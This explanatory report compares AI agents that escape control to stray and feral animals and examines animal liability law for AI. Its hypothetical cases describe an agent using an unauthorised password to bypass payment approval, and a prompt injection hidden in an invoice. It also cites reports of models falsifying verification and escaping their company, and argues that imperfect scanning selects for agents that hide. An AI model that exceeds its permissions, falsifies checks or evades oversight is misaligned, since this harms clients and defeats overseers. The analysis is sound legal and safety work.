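# Domestic, stray, feral and wild animals as an analogy for loss of control over AI agents

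## What domestic, stray, feral and wild mean, for animals and for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has connected to tools, accounts and computing power so that it can act with little step-by-step direction. Companies use agents for software engineering, research and customer service. People usually call it "loss of control" when such a system keeps acting and they can no longer direct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in use and finds several that describe AI systems operating outside human control or oversight.

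People have long lost control of some of the animals they bred, such as runaway dogs, the cats behind a restaurant and herds of horses with no owner. Biologists have studied what becomes of such animals, and courts have decided who is liable when one does harm. Some writers on AI now use the same vocabulary, most often the word "feral", for agents that have escaped the control of whoever set them up. Whether the analogy is useful depends first on what the words mean, and people use them loosely in everyday speech. For example, Americans call mustangs wild horses, though mustangs descend from domestic horses.

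### Six words for animals

According to *What do we owe feral animals?* (Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a **domestic** animal, such as the family dog, belongs to a lineage that has adapted genetically to living with humans, and itself lives under human control and care.

*The Australian dingo* (Ballard and Wilson, 2019) uses **tame** for a wild animal that has grown used to people and that people partly look after. In domestication, people also have a substantial influence over which animals breed. Ballard and Wilson quote the geographer Jared Diamond, who calls Hannibal's war elephants and the work elephants of modern Asia "just tamed wild individuals". Taming changes how one animal behaves, so a calf born in the forest would have to be tamed itself.

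A **stray**, such as a lost dog, is an animal that people raised but that is now out of its keeper's control because the keeper lost or abandoned it. The keeper is the person legally responsible for the animal, usually its owner or whoever possesses it.

A **feral** animal descends from domesticated ones but lives and breeds without human care. A mustang is feral, and it differs from a lost dog mostly by birth: the dog grew up in a house, while the mustang's mother and grandmother never lived in a stable. People don't always use the word this way, which matters later in this report. Gamborg and colleagues note that small-animal vets may call a single cat feral because nobody socialised it, and may stop using the word if the cat becomes used to people. Australians also apply the word to cane toads and red foxes, which people brought to the continent but never domesticated.

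**Wild** means belonging to a kind that nobody has domesticated, such as wolves. Gamborg and colleagues use the word only for such animals that also live independently, and they put zoo animals in a separate category. It is simpler to define "wild" by kind alone, so that a wolf in a zoo is still wild.

**Liminal** animals, such as city rats, live among people and off their infrastructure but belong to no one. The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed the category as a third alongside domesticated and wild, mainly for undomesticated animals that share living space with people. *Liminal Animals*, a Northeastern University research project on the ethics of such animals, excludes anything formerly domesticated but lists pigeons, although city pigeons descend largely from birds that people once kept. Defining liminal animals by how they live, whatever their ancestry, avoids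 this inconsistency by including feral animals. It also allows for animals moving in and out of the category. *How to Recognize Animals' Vulnerability*, an article on animal ethics, gives the blackbird as a species that became liminal only in the nineteenth century, and the rat as one that can be feral, liminal or domestic.

### What kind of animal, and who controls it now

These words mix two things: what kind of animal it is, which depends on its breeding history, and who controls it today. A work elephant is a wild kind of animal but has a keeper, and a lost dog is a domestic animal under no one's control, so anyone who hears only "wild" and "domestic" will guess wrong about which one a person controls.

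Gamborg and colleagues separate domestication from dependence on humans in a two-by-two table. A farmed sheep is domesticated and dependent, a mustang is domesticated and independent, an elephant in a sanctuary is dependent but has no domestic ancestry, and a black bear in the forest is neither domesticated nor dependent. They point out that an older scheme by Swart, which sorts animals by how far they depend on humans and how far they have adapted to them, has no good place for feral animals.

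Whether an animal is under human control can change much faster than what kind of animal it is. Control can lapse in an afternoon, when somebody leaves a gate open, and return as quickly. People sometimes tame feral cats and horses, and the offspring end up as ordinary domestic animals. Kind takes generations to change, and after long enough nobody may be able to say what it was, as with the dingo. Its ancestors reached Australia by boat between 3,500 and 12,000 years ago, and Ballard and Wilson could not establish whether people had ever domesticated them or had only tamed them. One test they propose is to look for duplication of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. If the dingo's ancestors were domestic dogs, dingoes should carry the duplication, unless it arose more than once among dogs. When Ballard and Wilson wrote, Western Australia's environment minister was planning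 to declare that the dingo was not fauna, which would let people in many places trap or kill it without permission. In their view, that policy took feral ancestry for granted.

The law does not always classify animals by ancestry, either. The horses of Sable Island, off Nova Scotia, descend from domestic horses that people brought there in 1760 to breed for sale. Since 1961 Canada has barred people from rounding them up, feeding them or giving them veterinary care, and the national park now manages them as wildlife.

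"Who controls it" also needs defining. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is always a matter of degree, and that it is relative to who is in control and at what level. This fits animals well. The owner of a cat that goes out at night can't control what it hunts, but can largely control where it eats breakfast. A lost dog is out of its owner's control, but comes under a warden's control once the warden catches it.

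### What an AI agent is made of

The core of an agent is its model, which consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. The instructions that tell a model what role to play and what to avoid greatly influence its behaviour, but they are not part of the model, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists those instructions among an agent's components, together with tools (for editing files, querying databases or controlling devices) and a memory that carries information from one task to the next. To act in the world, an agent also needs accounts (logins and payment details) and a computer to run on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding".

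The developer trains the model. The operator sets up and runs an agent built on it. They can be the same organization, but often one company runs an agent, such as a customer-service chatbot, on a model that another company trained. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and many instances can run at once. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

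The two questions about animals have rough equivalents for AI agents. The weights, and the training behind them, correspond to the breed, and whoever controls the instructions, the accounts and the machine corresponds to the keeper. One important difference is that a dog breeder has no further control over a puppy after selling it, whereas a developer that supplies its model over the network can refuse the agent's next request, leaving the agent with no model to run on. The developer loses that control if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. The cloud company that owns the machine also has some control over the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the parts of an agent as coming from a model provider, an application's owner, the makers of tools and a cloud host, and says that a single party rarely controls them all. While a dog usually has one keeper, an agent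 may have three or four parties that each control part of what a keeper would, and losing one of them need not mean losing the rest.

### Pairing the two

How closely people supervise agents varies a good deal in ordinary use. Staufer and colleagues cite a scale that runs from a user who directs the work to one who merely observes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that plans, adapts and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight", which matches the observer end of that scale. Running unattended therefore doesn't make an agent lost, just as being alone in the garden doesn't make a pet cat a stray, and the cases where something has gone wrong come further down the table.

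| Animal category | Familiar animal | Kind | Who controls it now | Candidate state of an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic, with its keeper | Dog on a lead | Domestic | Its keeper, closely | Supervised: a person watches or approves the steps that matter |
| Domestic, out alone | House cat at night | Domestic | Its keeper, loosely | Running unattended: the operator can still reach it and stop it |
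| Stray | Lost dog | Domestic | Nobody, until someone catches it | Cut off from its operator |
| Feral | Mustang | Domestic by descent | No keeper | Self-supporting: it obtains what it needs to run, and its copies carry on without an operator |
| Liminal | City rat | Wild, or domestic by descent | No keeper | Self-supporting on machines and accounts that belong to other people |
| Tame | Work elephant | Wild | Its keeper | No clear counterpart |
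| Wild | Wolf | Wild | No keeper, unless captive | None |

An agent can become cut off through ordinary events. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes instances that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. They use resources and take actions that others can still trace to the organisation, but nobody oversees them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) starts with an agent that trades on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. The agent pays for its own computing from a wallet its owner gave it, so it keeps trading after the owner dies or loses the keys.

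An agent can lose its operator without being able to support itself. It may stop when its prepaid account runs out, much as a lapdog in the woods may not survive the winter. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a self-supporting agent would have to acquire, manage and spend enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor.

Hu and Fangting call their orphaned agent feral, but by the animal definitions it is at first a stray, since people trained it and set it up before its keeper went missing. They nearly concede this, because they describe the agent behaving as usual at first and drifting only later, as its software changes and the market rewards some behaviours over others. "Feral" starts to fit when copies produce further copies and nobody looks after any of them. Their paper is speculative design, built around an invented technical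 standard dated 2035, so it is better evidence of how the word is spreading than of how such agents would behave. They do cite one working system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets and produce successor agents.

A rogue agent acts outside what its operator and developer authorised, and they have not yet brought it back under control. This is different from any of these states. An agent can go rogue while its operator is watching it, and an agent cut off from its operator may spend months doing exactly the job it was given.

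### Why the row for "wild" is empty

After the philosopher Maarten Boudry published an essay on whether AI would turn out feral or domesticated, a reader wrote in to correct his vocabulary. Wolves are not feral, the reader said, because humans never controlled their evolution, and for the same reason there can be no wild AI, only feral AI. Boudry accepted the point about wolves and changed his text. (In Dutch, he explained, one word covers both.)

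The reader seems right about AI as well. People wrote the training code for every AI system, chose the data and paid for the computing, so there was never a wild population of language models. The row for tame animals is therefore empty too, because only a wild animal can be tamed.

A wolf is wild because people did not make it, so an AI model is not wild in that sense, however imperfectly its developers shaped it. Still, training a model can look more like capturing an animal than breeding one. Developers first expose the model to billions of examples or more, and it picks up abilities that nobody selected one by one. Only afterwards do they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, much as people tame a captured elephant. "Domestic" may therefore suggest a more careful breeder than these systems have had, since a human-made system can have traits that no human chose.

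An old legal term for wild animals is *ferae naturae*, and nobody owns them until somebody catches them. No AI agent starts out unowned, so there is always a first keeper to ask about, even if that keeper is dead or bankrupt. A runaway agent also has no ancestral state to return to. Even in animals, *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) found that going feral does not simply reverse domestication. A very long line of agents that trained one another without human involvement might one day raise the same problem as the dingo, but the first agent in that line would still have come from somebody's data centre.

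### What the comparison has to carry over

An analogy is useful when it carries over relations, and for loss of control the relations that matter are who controls the thing, who benefits from it and who can stop it. A robot dog with a person at the remote control has none of these in common with a stray, although it looks like a dog. The dead man's trading program in Hu and Fangting's story resembles a lost dog in these relations, even though it has no body. The owner used to take the surplus that the program earned, and after his death the earnings keep the program running. Who benefits has changed in the same way for a herd of sheep that nobody shears any more.

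The analogy works less well for stopping agents. A warden can catch a dog, and a state can shoot a herd if gentler options fail. Similarly, a cloud host can stop an agent that runs on rented machines. But Hu and Fangting argue that no last resort exists for an agent on a blockchain designed so that nobody can switch it off, and they count this among the places where their own analogy fails.

The surface likeness between agents and animals also misleads, because "feral" suggests hunger and aggression. Staufer and colleagues explain that even "pursue" and "choose" are only shorthand when they write about agents, and an animal word suggests much more than those verbs do.

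People who agree on these terms can still disagree about the comparison. They dispute whether control is a matter of degree, as the cat out at night suggests, or whether an agent is either under control or not. They also dispute whether the last keeper, the breeder or nobody is responsible for harm after an escape, and whether life without a keeper would change an agent, as generations without people change a herd. It is unsettled whether an agent with no owner could support itself, since, as another of Boudry's readers observed, every processor in the world belongs to someone who wants to use it.

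## The view that agents should be treated as kept animals with answerable keepers

Most AI agents have an operator, just as most dogs that bite somebody have an owner. Lawyers who compare agents with animals therefore tend to start with the kept animal, because English and American courts worked out long ago when its keeper has to pay for the harm it does. A tiger's keeper has to pay even if he guarded it carefully, because tigers are a dangerous kind of animal. Dogs are normally harmless, so a dog's keeper has to pay regardless of care only if he knew that his dog was dangerous. Lawyers call a duty to pay that doesn't depend on carelessness strict liability, and they call the keeper's knowledge scienter.

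In most places a victim can also sue in negligence, by proving that the keeper failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a difference when the keeper was careful, or when the victim can't prove he was careless.

### The rule for animals

In the English case *May v Burdett* (1846), the defendant kept a monkey that he knew bit people, and it bit Mrs May. He argued that her and her husband's claim failed because they had not alleged that he guarded it carelessly. The court held him liable because he had kept the monkey knowing that it bit people, so a more secure cage would not have excused him.

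With tigers and elephants, courts presumed that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran out barking at a trained circus elephant, and the elephant went after it and knocked down a booth with a performer inside. The judge, Devlin, accepted that the elephant was tame but held the circus liable because elephants as a kind are dangerous. He gave the example of a man who wakes to find an escaped tiger on his bed and has a heart attack. The man would have a claim even if the tiger was friendly.

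The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales but kept their basic structure. A species is dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it causes, with a few exceptions. *Animals*, an Oxford University Press textbook chapter on the Act, gives the example of an elephant that causes damage by stumbling. Its keeper is liable even though clumsiness isn't why people fear elephants.

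For every other species, section 2(2) of the Act sets three conditions, and the victim has to meet all of them:

- The animal was likely to cause damage of this kind unless restrained, or the damage was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
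- The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows how broadly these conditions can apply. One night something unknown frightened three horses in a Devon field. They broke through the fencing and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly and so had not been negligent. Their liability therefore depended on section 2(2).

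The condition about damage was met, since a heavy animal loose on a fast road is likely to do severe damage if it hits a car. So was the condition about knowledge, because the Henleys knew that horses bolt when badly frightened. The Henleys disputed the condition about the characteristic, arguing that their horses were not abnormal because any horse would have bolted after such a fright. The House of Lords rejected this argument by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that horses don't normally bolt in blind panic except in particular circumstances, which is what the second half of the condition describes.

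This reading makes the rule much wider, since almost any behaviour is normal in some circumstances. According to the Oxford University Press chapter, the provision has become wider than its drafters seem to have intended, and one appeal judge, Lewison, was dismayed that it now attracts regular claims over ordinary riding accidents. Courts have even held a keeper liable for a horse that reared with no history of rearing, because horses in general sometimes rear. The knowledge condition still limits liability. In one case, an owner separated a cow from its calf, and the cow became violently agitated and did damage. The owner was not liable because there was no evidence that cows in general react so strongly.

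American law has much the same structure. Under section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. Section 23 extends this to any animal whose owner "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. Lawyers often call this the "one free bite" rule, though an owner can be liable even if the dog has never bitten anyone.

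States differ on when owners are liable for dog bites. *There Are No Bad Dogs, Only Bad Owners* counted about half of American jurisdictions in 2006 as imposing strict liability without proof that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. For years, New York did not let victims of a first bite sue even in negligence. That changed in 2025 with a case about a dog that bit a postal carrier, described in Marshall Dennehey's *All Bark and All Bite*. According to Barclay Damon's *Not Every Dog Gets a Free Bite*, a victim in New York can now claim strict liability if the owner knew or should have known of the danger, and negligence otherwise.

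There are three reasons to make even a careful keeper pay for the harm his animal does. A man with a pet tiger exposes his neighbours to a danger that they do not impose on him, and he gets nearly all the enjoyment. A negligence rule only encourages him to buy a better lock, whereas strict liability may persuade him to keep a safer pet. The victim would also struggle to prove what was wrong with the lock. These reasons are weaker for dogs, which are common, mostly harmless and often useful, so the law does not hold an ordinary owner strictly liable until he learns that his dog bites. After that, like the tiger's owner, he is choosing to keep a dangerous animal.

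### Three proposals for AI

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested the comparison in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016). He imagines that Farmer Jones's pet wolf, Fang, escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones has to pay even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang were a Chihuahua, Smith might get nothing unless he could show that Fang had been violent before. Scherer writes that the law could perhaps treat particularly risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, as wild animals, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record as domestic ones.

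The clause about a safety record departs from animal law. Bullu, the elephant in *Behrens*, had an excellent record but was still legally dangerous. Under Scherer's version, a new kind of system could start under the strict rule and move to the lenient one once it had a good safety record. The change seems sensible, because people have known for thousands of years which animals are dangerous but have no comparable experience of AI models.

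Scherer listed the animal rule beside four other models (corporations, employees, children and prisoners) and did not choose among them. In his longer treatment, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he favored a different approach. Pearson, in *Whodunit?* (2026), a student article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, quotes Scherer's conclusion that strict liability is "too blunt an instrument" for AI systems that learn, and reports that he preferred to adapt the rules on principals and their agents.

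Hilyard Nichols argued for the dog rule in *The First Byte Rule* (2023). In Pearson's account of the proposal, the developer counts as the AI system's owner and gets one strike, after which it is strictly liable for the harms the system causes. The rule is attractive because courts would have precedent from the first day and developers could tell in advance when they would have to pay.

In Harvard Gazette's interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, sorts AI agents by comparing them to dogs and their relatives. He rates each agent on how dangerous it is and on its "domesticity", meaning how closely it is tied to a responsible party who can control it. He compares military AI to a pitbull, dangerous but with a clear owner. He compares Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a discount the airline then refused to honour,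 to a Pomeranian. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. The case therefore supports the idea of an answerable keeper, but the customer won in negligence rather than under strict liability.

Weinstock's other two animals, the fox and the wolf, stand for agents without an owner. Scherer's wolf, Fang, does have an owner, Farmer Jones, who can be made to pay.

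### An agent with a known bad habit

Suppose a small accountancy firm runs an agent that prepares payments for its clients, and a member of staff has to approve each one. Before releasing the model behind the agent, its developer published test results showing that in 3 runs out of 100, an agent built on the model got round a block with a password it had no permission to use. One evening the firm's approval page stops working. The agent finds a partner's password in a shared folder, approves the payments itself and sends £40,000 of a client's money to a supplier that the firm had already paid. The supplier goes bankrupt the next week, and the client wants the money back.

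The habit is realistic. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which companies described models getting around constraints, falsifying verification and taking "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks.

The client's immediate difficulty is that the loss is only financial, whereas animal law grew up around physical harm such as bites and trampled crops. Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement cover physical harm, and the English Act covers damage to people and property. The client could sue the firm for breach of contract, but a stranger who lost money in the same way could not, and would recover nothing under the current dog rule.

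Negligence has the same gap. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches tort law at Yale and defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, calls it the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a consumer, the developer may owe nothing, because negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. An animal rule for agents would need a similar extension, and the rest of the example assumes a legislature has made one.

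Pearson thinks the wild-animal rule is untenable for ordinary users, because anyone can see that a bear or a Komodo dragon is dangerous, while ChatGPT looks harmless and its makers advertise it as easy to use. He adds that an AI model is not going to break out of a computer and attack the neighbour's toddler, "at least, not yet". The claim about breaking out is already out of date. Ramakrishnan refers to the first known example of a misaligned model escaping from the AI company that was using it internally and causing mischief outside.

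A larger problem with sorting models into wolves and dogs is that much of an agent's danger, unlike an animal's, comes from what its operator connects it to. Weinstock makes a related point when he says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The same model may pay bills for the accountants and correct spelling in the office next door. A law could reasonably class an agent that controls a power station as a wild animal, but the classification would have to depend on the agent's job as well as its model. The accountants' agent looks more like a dog, so the client would have to meet the three conditions.

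The condition about damage is easy to meet, because the damage need only be likely to happen or likely to be severe if it does. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment in three runs out of a hundred, such a payment may not be likely, but the damage is likely to be severe when it happens.

How the condition about abnormal characteristics applies depends on what the court compares the agent with. In *Curtis v Betts* (1990), which concerned a bull mastiff, the Court of Appeal treated breeds of dog as separate subspecies, and the Act's definition of "species" includes varieties. If each model counts as a breed, using stray passwords is normal for this breed, but only when something blocks its path. The condition is then met in the same way as it was for the Henleys' horses. If the court compares the agent with AI agents in general, and most of them do not use stray passwords, the habit is abnormal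 and the condition is met more simply.

If a model were compared only with itself, one that always ignored its permissions would have no abnormal characteristic, and its keeper would escape liability. For animals, the rule on dangerous species covers most cases like this, so a breed-by-breed rule for agents would need a category for wild agents as well.

It probably shouldn't matter much that the accountants' own instance had never misbehaved before. Courts have not insisted on a record for the individual horse, and the case for insisting on one is weaker with agents, because instances of a model share the same weights, while even two collies differ in temper. A test on one instance is therefore good evidence about another, though the firm's instructions or the agent's stored memory could give it a harmful tendency that the developer never saw. American law covers both shared and individual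 tendencies. Dog Bite Law's *The "Dangerous Propensity"* quotes the rule that a keeper must take notice of the general tendencies of the animal's class, and of any peculiar to the animal that he knows about or has been put on notice of.

Nichols's single strike also has to count against the model as a whole, because if every instance had its own free bite, a developer running a million copies would have a million free bites.

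**Do published test results count as knowledge?** A keeper can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone. Smith Gambrell Russell's *Every Dog is Entitled to One Bite* lists the evidence that New York courts accept: a previous attack, growling, snapping or baring teeth, how the owner restrained the dog, and its use as a guard dog. A test in which the model uses a forbidden password is rather like a growl. But the evidence has to concern the same kind of harm. Dog Bite Law notes that courts often refuse to treat chasing animals as proof that a dog will attack people, and a developer could argue that borrowing a password to finish a coding exercise is little evidence that the model would move money. In the accountants' case the argument would be weak, because the agent did in their office almost exactly what it did in the test.

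It also matters whether the partners read the results. The English Act requires that the keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, actually knew of the danger. If nobody at the firm opened the developer's report, the firm may escape liability, but if the junior who supervised the agent had read it, the requirement is met. The American standard is broader. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), heard by the New York Court of Appeals, the postal carrier's lawyer argued that an owner's notice of the danger need not be actual and that a jury may infer it from the circumstances. Other carriers had described the dog snarling and throwing itself at the window. The court let her claim go forward. On that approach, the firm should have known what the developer had published about its own product. This standard is better for agents, since the English one gives operators a reason not to read the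 developer's reports.

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders can't easily discover. A dog owner can't help hearing his dog growl, but a developer can decide not to run a test, or run it and keep the results quiet. A "should have known" standard helps only a little, because a court can hardly determine what a test nobody ran would have found. The wild-animal rule handles this problem better, since ignorance doesn't protect the keeper of a tiger from liability. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts who have the power to check that developers investigate properly.

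Under the Act, either owning or possessing an animal is enough to make someone its keeper, so an animal can have more than one. The accountants easily count as keepers of the agent, because they chose it, gave it a job and could have switched it off. A developer that has published the model's weights is probably not a keeper, just as a breeder is no longer the keeper of a puppy they have sold. A developer that runs the model on its own machines is more like a stable that looks after other people's horses, and could be a keeper alongside the accountants.

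The law of animals weakens one of Pearson's objections to Nichols. Pearson points out that developers don't control their models as a pet owner controls a dog, because nothing happens until a consumer opens the program. He then objects that making the consumer the owner instead would be too harsh. But the law can hold both the developer and the consumer liable to the client as keepers, and leave them to divide the damages.

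### If somebody tricks the agent

In another version of the story, the approval page works, but a fraudster sends the firm an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use any available password and pay £40,000 into the fraudster's account. The agent does so. The firm might say that the fraudster's act is like provoking a dog.

Provocation helps a keeper mainly when the victim did the provoking. The Act excuses the keeper where the damage was wholly the fault of the person who suffered it, and the Oxford University Press chapter cites a man who kicked a police dog before it bit him. The client in this story did nothing like that. The Act also excuses the keeper if the victim fully appreciated the risk and voluntarily accepted it, but a line about "automated tools" in the firm's terms of business would hardly show that. There is no general exception for what a stranger does, and in *Behrens*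 the circus had to pay even though the barking dog did not belong to it.

The stranger's act can also matter because the damage has to result from the characteristic that the keeper knew about. In *Jaundrill v Gillett* (1996) an intruder let horses out onto a road, and their keeper was not liable for the crash that followed, because the release caused it rather than anything peculiar about how horses behave. The fraudster's invoice is different because it exploited the habit described in the test results. If the fraudster had stolen a partner's login and ordered an ordinary payment, the agent's habit would have had nothing to do with the loss.

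Ramakrishnan also finds strict liability least plausible in cases of misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and another that makes e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malware much further. It seems absurd to make the developer pay in either case merely because it released a useful tool. His objection holds against a general rule of strict liability for misuse, but the animal rule is narrower. It covers damage that the animal does, and in both examples a person does the damage after getting help from a model.

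His argument is stronger when a user orders the agent itself to commit the theft. A man who sets his dog on somebody is liable for battery, and the user would be liable too. It is harder to say whether the developer should also pay as a second keeper. Ramakrishnan argues that models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that bears all the losses may withhold useful abilities. Discouraging people from keeping pet tigers does not deprive the public of similar benefits, which is a good reason not to apply the rule for tigers to general-purpose agents.

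### Sparing the user

Pearson's "negligence shield" would protect end users from liability for what an AI model does unless they were at least reckless. The loss would fall on the company that developed the model or brought it to market. He has in mind someone like an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a scandalous falsehood that an AI tool made up. He says such a person can't recognise the warning signs in a model as they would in a dog. The company knows the technology better and can prevent the harm at lower cost.

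Users would lose this protection if they had expertise in AI, had deliberately used a model obviously designed to be dangerous, or had already seen the same model do similar harm under their supervision. Pearson calls this last exception a modification of the first-bite rule. Although he rejects the comparison with animals, he keeps scienter for users and drops their liability for ordinary carelessness.

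That is persuasive for the blogger but much less so for the accountants. They gave an agent access to other people's money and left a password where the agent could find it, and the shield would excuse them as long as they weren't experts and had seen no trouble before. Pearson also suggests that a company could defeat the shield by requiring every user to take a tutorial on the model's dangers, because the user would then have the relevant knowledge. He sees this as an incentive to educate people, but it could also let a company shift liability back to the blogger with a short video.

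Ordinary negligence law would be enough to hold the accountants liable, since leaving passwords near an agent known to use them is careless. A keeper's strict liability would change the result only if they had locked everything a sensible firm would lock and the agent had still got through, as the Henleys' horses got through a decent fence. Negligence by the developer is harder to prove, because an outsider can seldom show what it did wrong in training. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine", which would let the victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

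The stronger version comes close to the keeper's rule in practice. They differ on whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution should pay for the loss or leave it with the client. For an agent with a documented habit, the reasoning in *May v Burdett* supports making the developer pay, because it knew about the habit and went on supplying the agent. For a harm that no test had suggested, a negligence rule seems fairer, and the dog rule leads to the same result.

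Both approaches need someone to sue. Ramakrishnan cites a California law that bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Weinstock suggests the equivalent of a dog collar. A bank's website, for example, could refuse any agent that carried nothing to identify its owner. The Act also deals with animals whose owners have lost them, which matters for who is liable after an escape. Weinstock expects some agents to have no traceable owner, with thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another and none tied to a person.

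## The dispute over whether AI agents could go feral

A stray agent would become feral only if its copies kept copying themselves and nobody chose which ones did. Academics have argued since 2023 about whether AI is heading that way.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, started the argument with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He predicted that AI systems would acquire evolved animals' drives to preserve themselves, dominate others and gather resources. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Hendrycks thinks that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Friederich and Boudry disagreed in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) and compared AI development to domestication. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels criticised that comparison in the *Proceedings of the National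 Academy of Sciences* and warned that AI may soon become "evolvable". Boudry answered with an essay and a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral". In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

Neither side denies that AI evolves in some sense, but they disagree about the kind of selection it is undergoing. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks explains that AI models meet these conditions because they differ, people copy them, and the ones that perform well are more likely to be reused. Farm sheep also meet these conditions and are not considered a threat, so meeting them does not by itself show that AI is dangerous.

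### Breeders and ecosystems

The abstract of the April paper, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The part that evolves could be a whole model, an agent's instructions, or an adapter (a small file of adjustments that changes how a model behaves).

Müller's group distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a Brighter Side of News article about the paper, gives the example of Promptbreeder, a program that improves the instructions people give to a language model. It varies the instructions, tests the variants and then varies the best ones again. The developers choose the test, so they decide what the next generation will be like, much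 as a sheep farmer does.

In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody chooses which versions to keep. Versions multiply in an open environment, and the ones that persist and spread become common. The group's main example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes small programs that copied themselves inside a computer, with processor time as their energy and memory as their raw material. Copying errors produced new variants, and Ray gave the programs no goal.

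Shorter programs took over first, because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, though Ray had not written or asked for any. They had lost some of the code for copying and used their neighbours' code. Resistant hosts came next, along with hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, a paper on what life in any medium has in common, adds that other simulated ecosystems produced similar kinds of interaction.

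Müller's group therefore predicts that AI evolving in an ecosystem would cheat, deceive and manipulate. They call such replication selfish because it comes at others' expense, as a parasite's did in Tierra, and the word doesn't imply a motive. The danger doesn't depend on great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

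The group's most useful argument, also in the release, is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for whatever escapes the control. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are loose on the internet, and 10 of them are invisible to the scanner used to find them. A sweep that deletes 99 per cent of the visible copies leaves about 100 of those and all 10 invisible ones, raising the invisible share from 0.1 to 9 per cent. A second sweep leaves one visible copy and the same 10 invisible ones. If the survivors then multiply, nearly all their descendants will be hard to find. This assumes that copies inherit the ability to hide and that nobody improves the scanner.

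Bacteria acquire resistance in the same way, but they have to wait for a chance mutation or pick up a gene from another bacterium. An AI system might work out what it needed and find the code online, or pass on what it had learned. Müller's group therefore expects AI to evolve much faster than living things, and suggests that the result could be a "major transition", like the origin of complex cells or multicellular animals. Brooks is not convinced, because the trends they cite, such as growing complexity and agents working in teams, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

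The April paper made more cautious claims about the present. According to The Brighter Side of News, it acknowledged that people still maintain all AI systems and that deployment rules restrict open-ended evolution. It also treated the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe.

### Why selection by people is less Darwinian

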